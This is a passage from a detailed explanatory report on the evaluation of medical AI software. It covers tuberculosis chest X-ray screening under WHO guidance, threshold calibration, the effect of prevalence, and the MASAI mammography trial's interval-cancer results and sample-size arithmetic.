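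Studies of how doctors respond to AI give some support to Jha's view that adding a human doesn't necessarily make the result safer. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that when software withheld answers it was unsure of, automation bias did less harm overall, but doctors missed more sick patients. This is a warning for referral as well as for drafts, because a doctor who knows that the software gave no answer may behave differently from a doctor without the software. *Beyond autonomy* (2026), a commentary that favours AI as a teammate, cites a 2024 paper in which experts gave up correct judgements when the AI disagreed.

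*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* found that radiologists spent 43% less time on examinations the AI had tagged as normal than on the rest. Some of that difference is reasonable, since the tagged images were probably easier. But the less time a radiologist spends on an image the AI has tagged as normal, the closer the process comes to autonomous clearing, even though she signs the report.

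In *Challenges for Responsible AI Design and Workflow Integration in Healthcare* (2024), researchers interviewed doctors about software that checks the position of feeding tubes on X-rays. One intensive care doctor thought colleagues might not open the image at all if the AI wrote its result straight into the patient's notes. The doctor suggested that the software fill in the note only after someone had opened the X-ray, which would at least put the image on the screen.

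AI can also make radiologists more cautious. A British radiologist interviewed for *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software* sought a second opinion on young patients' X-rays that they would have called normal if the AI had not marked them as abnormal. Others in the same study found cancers that the AI had missed, so at least some of them were still examining the X-rays themselves.

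The protection a signature gives also depends on who signs. Leiden is exploring whether radiographers or physician assistants could do a preliminary check of the X-rays that ChestLink clears. This would cost less than a radiologist's time and might satisfy a rule that requires a human. At the European Congress of Radiology in March 2026, a speaker, Gleeson, warned about people using AI to read X-rays without national training, an examination or an audit (AuntMinnieEurope (2026)). Someone who couldn't have read the X-ray alone is unlikely to catch an error the AI makes with high confidence.

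## Tuberculosis software used where the disease is common and where it is rare

Much of the world has no radiologist to sign a chest X-ray report, even one drafted by a machine. The shortage matters a great deal for tuberculosis, a bacterial infection that usually attacks the lungs and that drugs can cure. About 10.6 million people fell ill with it in 2022, and health services failed to detect 3.1 million of them, according to *Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey* (Qin, Van der Walt and colleagues, 2024). Since 2021 the World Health Organization (WHO) has accepted software as an alternative to a human reader. Its recommendation covers both clinics where one patient in five may have the disease and community screening where one person in 200 may have it.

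### What WHO recommends

WHO recommends that software "may be used in place of human readers" to interpret digital chest X-rays of people aged 15 and over in populations that need tuberculosis screening. The recommendation covers both screening, which means looking for the disease among people who haven't sought care, for example with an X-ray van, and triage, which means deciding which patients at a clinic need a tuberculosis test.

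The recommendation is conditional. Nguyen, Le-Quy and colleagues (2026) rated the certainty of the evidence as low to moderate in *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection*, a review with a WHO co-author. WHO (2025) kept the recommendation in its guideline on tuberculosis and comorbidities.

The experts who advised WHO in 2020 had three independent evaluations of three products, and didn't know the brand names. According to WHO's *Summary of the evidence and rationale*, they compared each product's specificity, at the threshold that found 90% of people with confirmed tuberculosis, with the results of human readers. The ranges for the software and the human readers overlapped so much that the experts saw little difference between them.

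WHO has since assessed individual products. FIND, a Geneva foundation that evaluates diagnostic tests, first ran them on an independent set of X-rays, and six met WHO's standards, according to EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025). WHO's policy statement, *Use of computer-aided detection software for tuberculosis screening* (2025), treats community and facility screening separately. WHO still doesn't recommend the software for children under 15 and requires a confirmatory test before anyone starts treatment.

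That test is usually a laboratory analysis of sputum, the mucus a patient coughs up. In the simplest arrangement WHO describes, no human reads the X-rays. Everyone who scores above the threshold gives a sample, and everyone below it goes home. The software therefore autonomously clears the people who go home, which WHO's policy already permits, whereas hospitals in Britain and the Netherlands can't yet use ChestLink this way. In more cautious arrangements, a person rereads every flagged X-ray and a tenth of the others, or reads all of them alongside the software.

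Tuberculosis software rules out only tuberculosis, though, whereas ChestLink checks for any abnormality. If the 60-year-old man with the cough had his X-ray taken in a van and the shadow on his lung was cancer, a low tuberculosis score would be correct, but he would be sent home. WHO lists the inability to detect other lung diseases as a drawback, and notes that missing them has different ethical consequences for someone who came for help than for someone who only accepted an invitation to be screened.

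None of these arrangements involves a handover. A flagged person gets a laboratory test, which is a better check than a second reader because it comes close to the ground truth. But normally only flagged people take the test, so the missed cases stay hidden.

### How a programme sets its threshold

Most products score each X-ray from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100. Many makers don't supply a threshold, so the tuberculosis programme has to choose one. Each false alarm leads to a sputum test, but raising the threshold to reduce testing misses more cases, especially mild ones. Nguyen and colleagues therefore call the choice a decision for the programme and not just a technical setting. The choice depends on how many sputum tests a country can pay for.

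WHO's experts also found that the same product at the same threshold had quite different accuracy from one setting to another. This is why WHO asks for local calibration, and in April 2021 it published a toolkit for the purpose, WHO's *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters*. A programme proceeds roughly as follows:

1. It defines the setting and the people. A city hospital, a health centre for miners and screening in a rural area may each need their own study.
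2. It recruits people who are typical of that setting, and gives every one of them an X-ray and a sputum test, whatever the X-ray shows.
3. It runs the software on the X-rays and records the scores.
4. For each possible threshold, it calculates sensitivity and specificity from the sputum results.
5. It estimates the missed cases, the unnecessary tests and the cost at each threshold, and picks one.

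The study is expensive because everyone has to give sputum, including people whose X-rays look normal. Otherwise the programme would never learn about the cases the software missed. To measure a sensitivity of 90% to within five percentage points, it needs about 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.05², or 138, people with tuberculosis. That requires recruiting 690 people if 20% of those tested are sick, 6,900 at WHO's example prevalence of 2%, and 27,600 at 0.5%. WHO warns that the cost may become prohibitive when prevalence is below about 1%.

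A cheaper design starts with people whose diagnosis is already known, 138 with tuberculosis and 138 without. But patients from a clinic's records are usually sicker than those an X-ray van would find, so a threshold that works for them may be too high for the van. This design also can't be used to estimate prevalence, because the researchers choose how many sick people to include. Reliable calibration is therefore most expensive where the disease is rare.

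### The same accuracy in two places

The effect of prevalence on a result can be worked out by counting people. Suppose a programme tests N people, a share p of whom have tuberculosis. The software flags sensitivity × p × N people with the disease and (1 − specificity) × (1 − p) × N people without it. PPV is the first number divided by the sum of the two. N cancels, which leaves the PPV formula given earlier. The same steps for the people the software clears give NPV.

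A worked example can use a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, the targets WHO set in 2014 for a tuberculosis triage test. Researchers still commonly use these targets, although WHO issued new target profiles for screening tests in 2025. WHO expects a prevalence of 10–20% in triage and below 5% in screening, and real figures fall in these ranges. Of 1,890 people studied in Lusaka, most of them with symptoms, 15.3% had the disease (Somwe, Maimbolwa and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating InferVision's Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) algorithm for Tuberculosis (TB) screening, Lusaka, Zambia*). *Clinical outcomes of participants of a TB prevalence survey* mentions proposals to screen the general population wherever prevalence is at least 0.5%.

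| Per 10,000 people tested | Clinic, prevalence 20% | Community, prevalence 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Have tuberculosis | 2,000 | 50 |
| Flagged, with tuberculosis | 1,800 | 45 |
| Flagged, without tuberculosis | 2,400 | 2,985 |
| Cleared, without tuberculosis | 5,600 | 6,965 |
| Cleared, with tuberculosis (missed) | 200 | 5 |
| PPV | 42.9% | 1.5% |
| NPV | 96.6% | 99.9% |
| Sputum tests for each case found | 2.3 | 67 |

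The software misses one sick person in ten in both places, so its NPV is higher in the community only because the disease is rarer there.

Odds make it easier to separate the software's contribution from the population's. The clinic has one person with tuberculosis for every four without it, so the odds of tuberculosis are 1:4. A flag multiplies the odds by sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity), which is 3, and a clear result divides them by specificity ÷ (1 − sensitivity), which is 7. A clear result therefore lowers a person's odds from 1:4 to 1:28 in the clinic, and from 1:199 to 1:1,393 in the community. The software reduces the odds by the same factor in both places, and the final odds differ only because the odds before the X-ray did.

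Overall accuracy, the share of all results that are right, is higher in the clinic, whereas NPV is higher in the community. *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests* gives accuracy as sensitivity × prevalence + specificity × (1 − prevalence), which comes to 74% in the clinic and 70.1% in the community. The choice of measure therefore affects where the software appears to work better.

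The high NPV is still correct, and it is misleading only as evidence of the software's quality. A woman cleared in the community has only a 1 in 1,394 chance of being ill, compared with 1 in 29 in the clinic. A health ministry would also be right to worry more about 200 missed patients than about 5. *Implications of the impact of prevalence on test thresholds and outcomes* makes the related point that prevalence determines the absolute numbers of missed cases and of healthy people treated, whatever a test's sensitivity and specificity.

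A poor country may not be able to afford 67 sputum tests per case found. If a community programme could test only about one person in ten, it would have to raise the software's threshold. Under that limit, the best product in Qin and colleagues' model of a population with 2% prevalence still found 75.2% of people with tuberculosis. With the same sensitivity, the community programme would find about 38 of its 50 cases, using roughly 1,000 tests instead of 3,030.

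### Twelve products, one set of X-rays

Qin and colleagues compared 12 commercial products on X-rays from South Africa's national tuberculosis survey, which screened 35,191 people between 2017 and 2019. They used the images of all 258 eligible people whose sputum tested positive by molecular test or culture, and of 516 randomly chosen people whose sputum tested negative. The makers had no access to the images, apart from four test files that the researchers left out of the study.

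The products differed widely in how well they separated sick people from healthy ones. The area under the curve, or AUC, is the chance that a product scores a randomly chosen sick person higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. The AUC was about 0.90 for the best two products, Lunit and Nexus, and below 0.80 for the worst three. The next table gives results for six products. CAD4TB scores from 0 to 100 and the others from 0 to 1.

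| Product | Threshold for about 90% sensitivity | Specificity at that threshold | Sensitivity at the middle of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunit | 0.07 | 67.7% | 80.2% |
| Nexus | 0.48 | 67.1% | 89.1% |
| JF CXR-2 | 0.23 | 62.7% | 86.0% |
| qXR | 0.18 | 62.3% | 80.6% |
| ChestEye | 0.08 | 61.3% | below 50% |
| CAD4TB | 3 | 55.7% | 64.0% |

ChestEye is made by Oxipit, which also makes ChestLink. It ranked fifth in specificity at about 90% sensitivity, but a programme using it with a threshold of 0.5, as some manufacturers advise, would have missed more than half of the people with tuberculosis. The same score evidently means different things in different products.

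The same score from the same product also means different things in different places. In an earlier evaluation, a threshold of 50 gave the same version of CAD4TB 90% sensitivity, but in South Africa that threshold found only 64.0% of people with tuberculosis. *Independent evaluation of 12 artificial intelligence solutions for the detection of tuberculosis* (2021) tested products on a group of mostly older people, fewer than 1% of whom had HIV. Thresholds that gave qXR, CAD4TB and InferRead more than 95% sensitivity in that group gave 83%, 66% and 76% in South Africa. The type of X-ray equipment also affected some products in the 2021 comparison.

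Within South Africa, results depended on the patient:

- Age: 11 of the 12 products did better with people aged 15 to 34 than with those aged 55 and over.
- Earlier tuberculosis: old scars can look like new disease. With a threshold of 0.5, qXR correctly cleared 87.3% of healthy people who had never had tuberculosis but only 37.3% of those who had.
- HIV: people with HIV often have less obvious signs of tuberculosis on an X-ray. AUCs were generally lower for them, but the differences could have been due to chance, and only 65 of the 258 sick people had HIV.

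A programme could set different thresholds for people with and without earlier tuberculosis. To find 90% of current cases, qXR needed a threshold of 0.34 for the first group and 0.14 for the second. Specificity in the first group was still only 33.0%, so about two in three of its members without current tuberculosis would go for a sputum test.

The study probably makes the software look better than it is. The survey collected sputum only from people who had symptoms or a suspicious X-ray, so the results leave out anyone who had tuberculosis without either. A third of the participants had tuberculosis, a far higher share than any real programme would find, so Lunit's PPV at the 0.07 threshold was about 58%. At a prevalence of 2%, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of about 5%.

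Some of the false alarms may have been real disease. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Chest X-ray Computer-Aided Detection Software* followed 483 South Africans who lived with someone who had drug-resistant tuberculosis, for a median of 4.6 years. Of those the software flagged but whose routine sputum test was negative, more than 30% were later diagnosed with tuberculosis, either through more thorough sputum tests or during the follow-up. Presumably some were ill from the start and others fell ill later. So even a laboratory test may give the wrong ground truth, and measuring the software against a single test may understate its specificity.

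### What one X-ray can't show

WHO's recommendation already includes something like an operational design domain. It covers tuberculosis of the lungs in people aged 15 and over, using digital X-rays taken from the front or back. Software could check most of these limits from the image file. The file may not record HIV status or earlier tuberculosis, but a health worker can find out by asking, if people know and are willing to say. In Qin and colleagues' study, 19% of people had no known HIV status.

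Prevalence is harder to include because, unlike rain on a road, it doesn't show in a single image, and a patient is unlikely to know how common tuberculosis is where she lives.

The right decision about a patient depends on how common tuberculosis is where she is tested. Suppose her X-ray has faint shadows that mean a 30% chance of tuberculosis in a clinic with 20% prevalence. The odds of tuberculosis before any X-ray are about 50 times lower in the community. If sick people's X-rays look the same in both places, and healthy people's do too, her odds there are also 50 times lower, and her chance of having the disease is about 0.9%. A programme willing to do 50 sputum tests to find one case should test anyone with a chance above 2%, so it would test her in the clinic but not in the community, even though the X-ray and the software are the same.

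Prevalence belongs in the operational design domain of a program that sends people home, because the program decides using a threshold that somebody chose for a particular population, and that threshold may be wrong elsewhere. It can reasonably be left out for software that only describes what it finds, since that software reads the image equally well whether tuberculosis is common or rare. Ghuwalewala and colleagues name a change in prevalence as one reason a system's performance declines, and they recommend continuous monitoring. However, they discuss this change under Level 5, not under their conditional Level 3.

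### Estimating prevalence from many scores

Although one X-ray can't show prevalence, several thousand can give an estimate of it. If the software flags a share q of the people tested, that share consists of the sick it catches and the healthy it flags by mistake:

q = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

Solving for prevalence gives:

p = (q + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

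In the worked example, the software flags 42% of people in the clinic, and the formula gives a prevalence of 0.12 ÷ 0.6, or 20%. In the community, it flags 30.3%, and the formula gives 0.5%. This calculation requires no sputum tests, so the software could in principle monitor its own operational design domain, much as a car monitors the weather.

Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, showed what a hospital could do with such an estimate. It would first obtain the local prevalence, from medical records, epidemiological studies or the scores themselves. It would then adjust the software's scores, giving each class of patient a weight equal to its share in the new place divided by its share in the development data. Finally, it would choose the decision with the lowest expected cost. With two possible errors, that cost is:

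p × (1 − sensitivity) × cost of a missed case + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity) × cost of a false alarm

The method needs no new images with confirmed diagnoses and works with software whose inner workings are unknown. Godau and colleagues tested it on 30 medical image tasks, including X-rays, and it reduced the expected cost by 25% on average compared with leaving the scores unchanged. It still worked when their estimates of prevalence were slightly wrong. Thresholds tuned on the development data didn't carry over to data with a different prevalence. Few researchers seem to take this into account. Of 53 papers that used the same data, only one explicitly mentioned recalibrating the software. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), on early cancer in the oesophagus, still describes the problem as neglected in ordinary development practice.

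The tests covered only part of the range of prevalence that matters for tuberculosis. In the most unbalanced data, the most common class was ten times as frequent as the rarest. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, that means a prevalence of about 9%, which is close to that of a triage clinic. The tests did not cover a prevalence as low as 0.5%, where people without tuberculosis outnumber those with it by 199 to 1.

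The prevalence estimate is also unreliable where the disease is rare. Even if sensitivity and specificity are known exactly, chance alone would move an estimate from 10,000 X-rays by up to about 1.5 percentage points either way. The programme would get a figure between 18.4% and 21.6% in the clinic, which is good enough, but in the community it couldn't distinguish a prevalence of 0.5% from zero or from 2%. Methods that use all the scores, instead of only counting those above a threshold, would do somewhat better.

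A more serious problem is that the formula treats sensitivity and specificity as fixed. If specificity in the community were 69% instead of 70%, perhaps because of a different X-ray machine, the software would flag 31.3% of people and the formula would give a prevalence of 2.2%, more than four times the true figure.

*Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) describes a method meant to distinguish the two kinds of change. The method compares a batch of new images with a reference set, using both the software's scores and a general summary of the images' features. If they differ, it estimates the new prevalence from the scores and resamples the reference set to match. If the image features then agree, the cause was prevalence. If they still differ, the images themselves have changed, with or without a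 change in prevalence.

Roschewitz and colleagues compared both scores and features because each comparison was poor at detecting one type of change. Scores were better at revealing a change in prevalence. But when the mix of mammography machines changed, comparing scores detected only 25% of the changes in batches of 250 examinations, while comparing features using any trained network detected at least 80%. They warn that correcting for prevalence when the images have changed can make the software much worse. Their chest X-ray tests used pneumonia, with batches of 100 to 1,000 images and changes created by resampling. These tests are encouraging, but they provide little evidence of how well the method would work for a disease that affects five people in a thousand.

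### When the patients are different too

*Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* notes that study design and population can make a test's sensitivity and specificity vary indirectly with prevalence, although it, like textbooks generally, treats them as properties that stay the same wherever the test is used. In tuberculosis they often will vary, because places with different prevalence also have different patients. People with tuberculosis who come to a clinic tend to have symptoms and more advanced disease, while those found in a community survey often feel well and have fainter signs on their X-rays. WHO gives this difference as a reason for local calibration, along with HIV, smoking and other lung diseases.

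When software moves from a clinic to a village, Godau and colleagues' correction therefore depends on a doubtful assumption, that sick people's X-rays look alike in both places. They acknowledge that they ignore changes in how a disease appears, and they consider validation on data from the new place indispensable.

The worked example was also too favorable to the software. Suppose that in the community it finds only 64% of people with tuberculosis, as CAD4TB did in South Africa with a threshold from elsewhere, and that specificity stays at 70%. It would then miss 18 of the 50 people with the disease instead of 5. Its NPV would fall only from 99.9% to 99.7%, and the share of people it flags from 30.3% to 30.2%, changes too small to alert anyone.

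For tuberculosis software, an operational design domain has to specify a software version, a threshold and a place where somebody has checked the two together, so a list of conditions on a product's label can't serve as one. Nguyen and colleagues want programmes to repeat the check after every substantial update, since a new version may need a new threshold. A programme that finds and treats cases should also expect prevalence to fall over the years.

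The most direct check would be to test sputum from a random sample of the people the software cleared. In the clinic, testing 1,000 of these people would find about 34 missed cases, enough to show whether the software was working as intended. In the community, it would find an average of 0.7 if sensitivity were 90% and 2.6 if it had dropped to 64%, so a programme that found one missed case couldn't tell which sensitivity was correct.

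## The MASAI mammography trial and errors that appear up to two years later

A tuberculosis programme can estimate how many cases its software missed by testing sputum from a sample of the people the software cleared. Breast screening has no check this simple. A biopsy takes tissue from a suspicious spot, which a normal mammogram doesn't show, and giving every woman an MRI scan would be very expensive. Screening programmes therefore wait and count interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between a normal screening result and the next screening.

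MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), run in Sweden, was the first completed randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening. Its main outcome was interval cancers. The first women joined in April 2021, and the researchers published the interval cancer result in January 2026.

### One reader or two

European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. The MASAI researchers tested whether software could identify mammograms that need only one reader. They ran the trial at four sites in south-west Sweden, within the national screening programme, which invites women aged 40 to 74 every 18 months to two years. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) describe the method in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*.

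Of 106,106 women who came for screening, 172 declined to take part. The hospital's image archive randomly assigned the other 105,934 to one of two groups after a radiographer had taken the pictures, so neither the women nor the radiographers knew the assignments. The radiologists did know them, and before each reading session they rolled a die to decide which group's images to read.

In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, 7.2% of the total. On mammograms scoring 8 or above, the program also marked suspicious spots, which the radiologists displayed only after looking at the image without them. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

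Lång and colleagues let the radiologists see the score, hoping that low scores would help them avoid false alarms and high scores would help them avoid overlooking cancers. The radiologists still decided whom to recall. The researchers told them to recall women in the riskiest 1% unless the finding was obviously a false alarm, but the radiologists recalled only 38.9% of these women.

The score only decides how many radiologists read an image, so there is no handover here either. When the software failed to process 342 mammograms, two radiologists read them in the usual way.

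### Missed cancers in both groups

The detection results in the table come from Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, and the final results come from Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*. The numbers of interval cancers come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

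| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

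The main question was whether halving the reading would let more cancers through. Before the trial, the researchers set a non-inferiority margin of 20%, meaning they would accept at most a fifth more interval cancers in the AI group. To meet it, the ratio of the interval cancer rate in the AI group to that in the control group had to have a confidence interval (the range of ratios compatible with the data) entirely below 1.2. The ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so AI-supported reading narrowly met the margin.

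The trial can't establish the 12% reduction in interval cancers that news reports often described, because a difference of this size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.41). The confidence interval in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* runs from 70 fewer to 28 more interval cancers per 100,000 women screened. Gommers and colleagues acknowledged that the trial was too small to show superiority, as Hall (2026) reported in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact in Reducing*.

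The AI group also had fewer interval cancers of the more serious types, with 75 invasive cancers against 89 in the control group, 38 that were larger than 2 cm or otherwise advanced against 48, and 43 of the more aggressive subtypes against 59. These differences are encouraging, but the counts are small and the researchers reported them only descriptively.

The higher sensitivity is better established (p = 0.031). It comes mostly from the 76 additional cancers that radiologists found at screening, since the two groups differed by only 11 interval cancers.

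### A radiologist read every mammogram

For most women, MASAI compared one human reader with two. A human read every mammogram, so the researchers didn't test autonomous clearing, and their result can't show how many cancers software would miss by itself.

The interim data allow a rough estimate of what would happen if software cleared low-risk women without a radiologist. Among the first 39,996 women in the AI group, 30,464 had scores of 1 to 7, and radiologists found six cancers in them. If the software had cleared these women on its own, screening would have missed those six cancers. That would add 0.15 per 1,000 women screened to an interval cancer rate of about 1.55, a rise of roughly a tenth. Clearing them this way would also have spared 253 women an unnecessary recall.

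An older set of mammograms gives a slightly worse estimate. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the same version of Transpara on 117,709 examinations from Norway, each of which two radiologists had read without AI. Of the cancers the radiologists had found, 32 received scores of 1 to 7 from the software. Missing all 32 would have raised the number of interval cancers from 200 to 232. That 16% increase is within MASAI's 20% margin, but only by four percentage points.

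Neither estimate can replace a trial. Six cancers is a small number, so the true figure for a group of that size could plausibly be anywhere from two to 13. Radiologists also respond to symptoms, and of the 440 recalls among women with scores of 1 to 9, 114 were because of something the woman had reported, such as a lump. A programme that let software clear mammograms would need another way to act on those symptoms. Finally, some women whose cancers surfaced later might have had a correct reading if the radiologist hadn't seen a reassuring score.

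### From the first mammogram to the result

| Date | Months since the start | Event |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | 0 | The first women join |
| September 2022 | 17 | The researchers have a preliminary count of cancers found among 80,000 women and decide to continue |
| December 2022 | 20 | The last women join |
| August 2023 | 28 | First publication: 44.3% fewer readings, and 6.1 cancers found per 1,000 women against 5.1 |
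| December 2024 | 44 | Two years have passed since the last woman joined |
| February 2025 | 46 | Second publication: 44.2% fewer readings, and 6.4 cancers found per 1,000 women against 5.0 |
| January 2026 | 57 | Third publication: 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women against 1.76 |

The two-year follow-up appears to have ended in December 2024, based on the date of the last mammogram and the researchers' plan, although Lund University's announcement gives December 2025. The researchers also allowed six months for the remaining diagnoses to reach the regional cancer registry.

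The researchers could measure the reduction in workload as soon as radiologists had read the images, and the number of cancers found soon after the recalled women had their tests. These early results were enough to decide whether to stop the trial. The researchers had set a safety minimum of 3 cancers found per 1,000 women, because one reader might find fewer cancers than two readers would, and the AI group was well above it.

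Finding more cancers doesn't guarantee fewer interval cancers, however. Lång and colleagues gave the example of tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography that finds more cancers than ordinary mammography but hasn't convincingly reduced interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers may grow so slowly that they would never have surfaced between screenings. The trial's first two publications showed that AI-supported reading saved work and found more cancers, but not whether it missed more of the dangerous ones.

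MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara, but version 2.1 became available to clinics in December 2024, the month the two-year follow-up ended and before the final result arrived. Larsen and colleagues compared the two versions on their Norwegian examinations, whose outcomes they already knew. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers the share stayed at about 45%, although 23 of the 200 rose to the top score and 24 fell from it.

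Retesting old mammograms is much faster than running another trial, and Lång and colleagues have stored the MASAI images so that researchers can test later versions of the software on them. But retesting can't show how radiologists would react to the new scores. If a cancer's score falls from 10 to 9, the woman loses her second reader, and whether the remaining reader sees the tumour depends on that radiologist as well as the software.

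### Cancers that nobody counts

Even after two years, the researchers had only part of the ground truth. They recalled 2,137 of the 105,915 women they analysed, about 2%, for more tests. For the other 98%, a missed cancer counted only if it was diagnosed before the next screening or within two years. Statisticians call this partial verification, because the result under evaluation determines who gets the test that could confirm it.

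A comparison of the two groups suggests that this leaves many cancers uncounted. Doctors found 420 cancers in the AI group (338 at screening and 82 afterwards) and 355 in the control group. The groups were almost the same size and women were assigned to them at random, so they should have had about the same number of tumours. The gap was 65, and chance alone would produce a gap of more than about 55 in only one trial in 20. Some women in the control group probably had cancers that were still undetected at the end of the follow-up.

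Undiscovered cancers make the measured sensitivity too high. The control group's 73.8% is 262 of the 355 known cancers. If the group really had 420, its sensitivity was about 62%. The AI group's 80.5% is presumably too high as well, since that group must also have had some undiscovered cancers.

The problem is clearest for in situ cancer, abnormal cells that haven't yet invaded the surrounding tissue. Radiologists found 68 of these cancers in the AI group and 45 in the control group, yet measured sensitivity was slightly lower with AI, at 90.7% against 91.8%, as Allegretto reported in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*. In situ cancers often cause no symptoms, so a missed one is unlikely to be discovered within two years and lower the measured sensitivity. Some would never cause harm, and finding them leads to unnecessary treatment. Hernström and colleagues found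 no increase in the lowest-grade in situ cancers, which are the most likely to be harmless, but found nine more of intermediate grade.

A missed cancer may also come to light by accident. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* describes 18 cancers that surfaced after a normal mammogram, in patients who had had breast surgery or carried a marker from an earlier biopsy. Eight formed a lump that someone could feel, nine turned up on MRI scans done because the patients were at high risk, and one turned up on a chest CT. Without the MRI scans, half of these cancers might have stayed hidden longer. The median delay was 239 days.

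Not every interval cancer is a mistake. Some tumours grow quickly after the mammogram, and others don't show on it. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (2025), Subelack, Morant and colleagues gave three experienced radiologists the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers, mixed with 90 normal ones. The radiologists agreed that 37 of the 119 women should have had more tests, but found too little to justify any for the other 82 (68.9%).

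An AI program that Subelack and colleagues tested on the same images didn't do much better with those 82. It gave a score of at least 50 out of 100 to 13.4% of them, the same share as among women without cancer. Even among the 37, fifteen weren't simple reading errors, because the women had further tests after their original screening that failed to find the cancer.

The share of interval cancers classified as missed depends on how radiologists review the screening images. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, reviewers who had information about each cancer classified 41% of 46 interval cancers as truly invisible at screening and 17% as clear misses. The rest showed faint signs that a reasonable radiologist might have dismissed. Such signs are easier to recognise when the reviewer already knows there is a tumour.

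A hospital therefore can't treat its number of interval cancers as its number of errors. The number is useful mainly for comparing two groups, because cancers that no reader could have seen should occur equally often in both. Lång told Allegretto that her team is now checking which MASAI interval cancers were visible in retrospect. The team also plans to study the next screening round, where some of the uncounted cancers should appear.

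Researchers sometimes wait even longer before calling a woman healthy. *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI) on screening* required two further normal screening rounds, with up to six years of follow-up for interval cancers. Measuring an effect on deaths would take longer still. Lång told Live Science, in *'A second set of eyes'*, that the interval cancer rate is a very good surrogate for breast cancer mortality, but Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, notes that none of the three MASAI analyses measured mortality or overdiagnosis, so the effect of AI-supported reading on either is unknown.

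### How many women a trial needs

Suppose that a programme wants to let software clear some mammograms alone, and that double reading leaves 1.8 interval cancers per 1,000 women. It wants to be able to detect a rise to 2.2. The usual formula for the number of women in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.0018 and p₂ is 0.0022. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance (its "power") of detecting the rise if it is real. The result is about 196,000 women in each group, or 392,000 in all.

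The trial would need this many women because interval cancers are rare. A group of 196,000 would have about 353 interval cancers with double reading and 431 with the software, a difference of 78. Chance alone typically changes the difference between two groups of this size by about 28, so a smaller trial could easily miss the increase.

| Rise from 1.8 interval cancers per 1,000 | Women in each group | Time to recruit both groups at MASAI's pace |
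|---|---|---|
| To 2.2 | 196,000 | 6 years |
| To 2.7 | 44,000 | 16 months |
| To 3.6 | 13,000 | 5 months |

In every row, the programme then has to wait two more years. A large country could recruit faster. Norway's programme, which screens about 250,000 women a year, could fill both groups of the largest trial in about 19 months. But the Swiss programme in Subelack and colleagues' study screened only 151,233 women from 2010 to 2019, too few to fill even one of those groups.

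Ending the follow-up early doesn't help much. Of the 119 Swiss interval cancers, 14 appeared within six months of the mammogram, 30 between six and 12 months, 36 between 12 and 18 months, and 39 between 18 and 24 months. A trial with only one year of follow-up would include 37% of these cancers, and would need about 530,000 women in each group to detect the same relative increase.

MASAI was smaller than the largest of these trials because it was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20% in interval cancers. Its researchers calculated that 100,000 women would give them at least 80% power, but that figure appears to depend on AI-supported reading being better than double reading. By the standard approximation, with about 93 interval cancers in each group, a trial of two equally good methods would meet the 20% margin only about one time in four. The chance reaches 80% only if AI-supported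 reading prevents nearly a quarter of interval cancers. Software that clears mammograms alone is less likely to have such an advantage, because it removes one reader without helping the other.

### Why crashes are easier to count

A supporter of autonomous diagnosis could object that self-driving cars have the same problem, because fatal crashes are rare too. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated how much driving a safety test would take in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The death rate on American roads was about 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that an automated car is at least as safe as human drivers, a company would need about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far.

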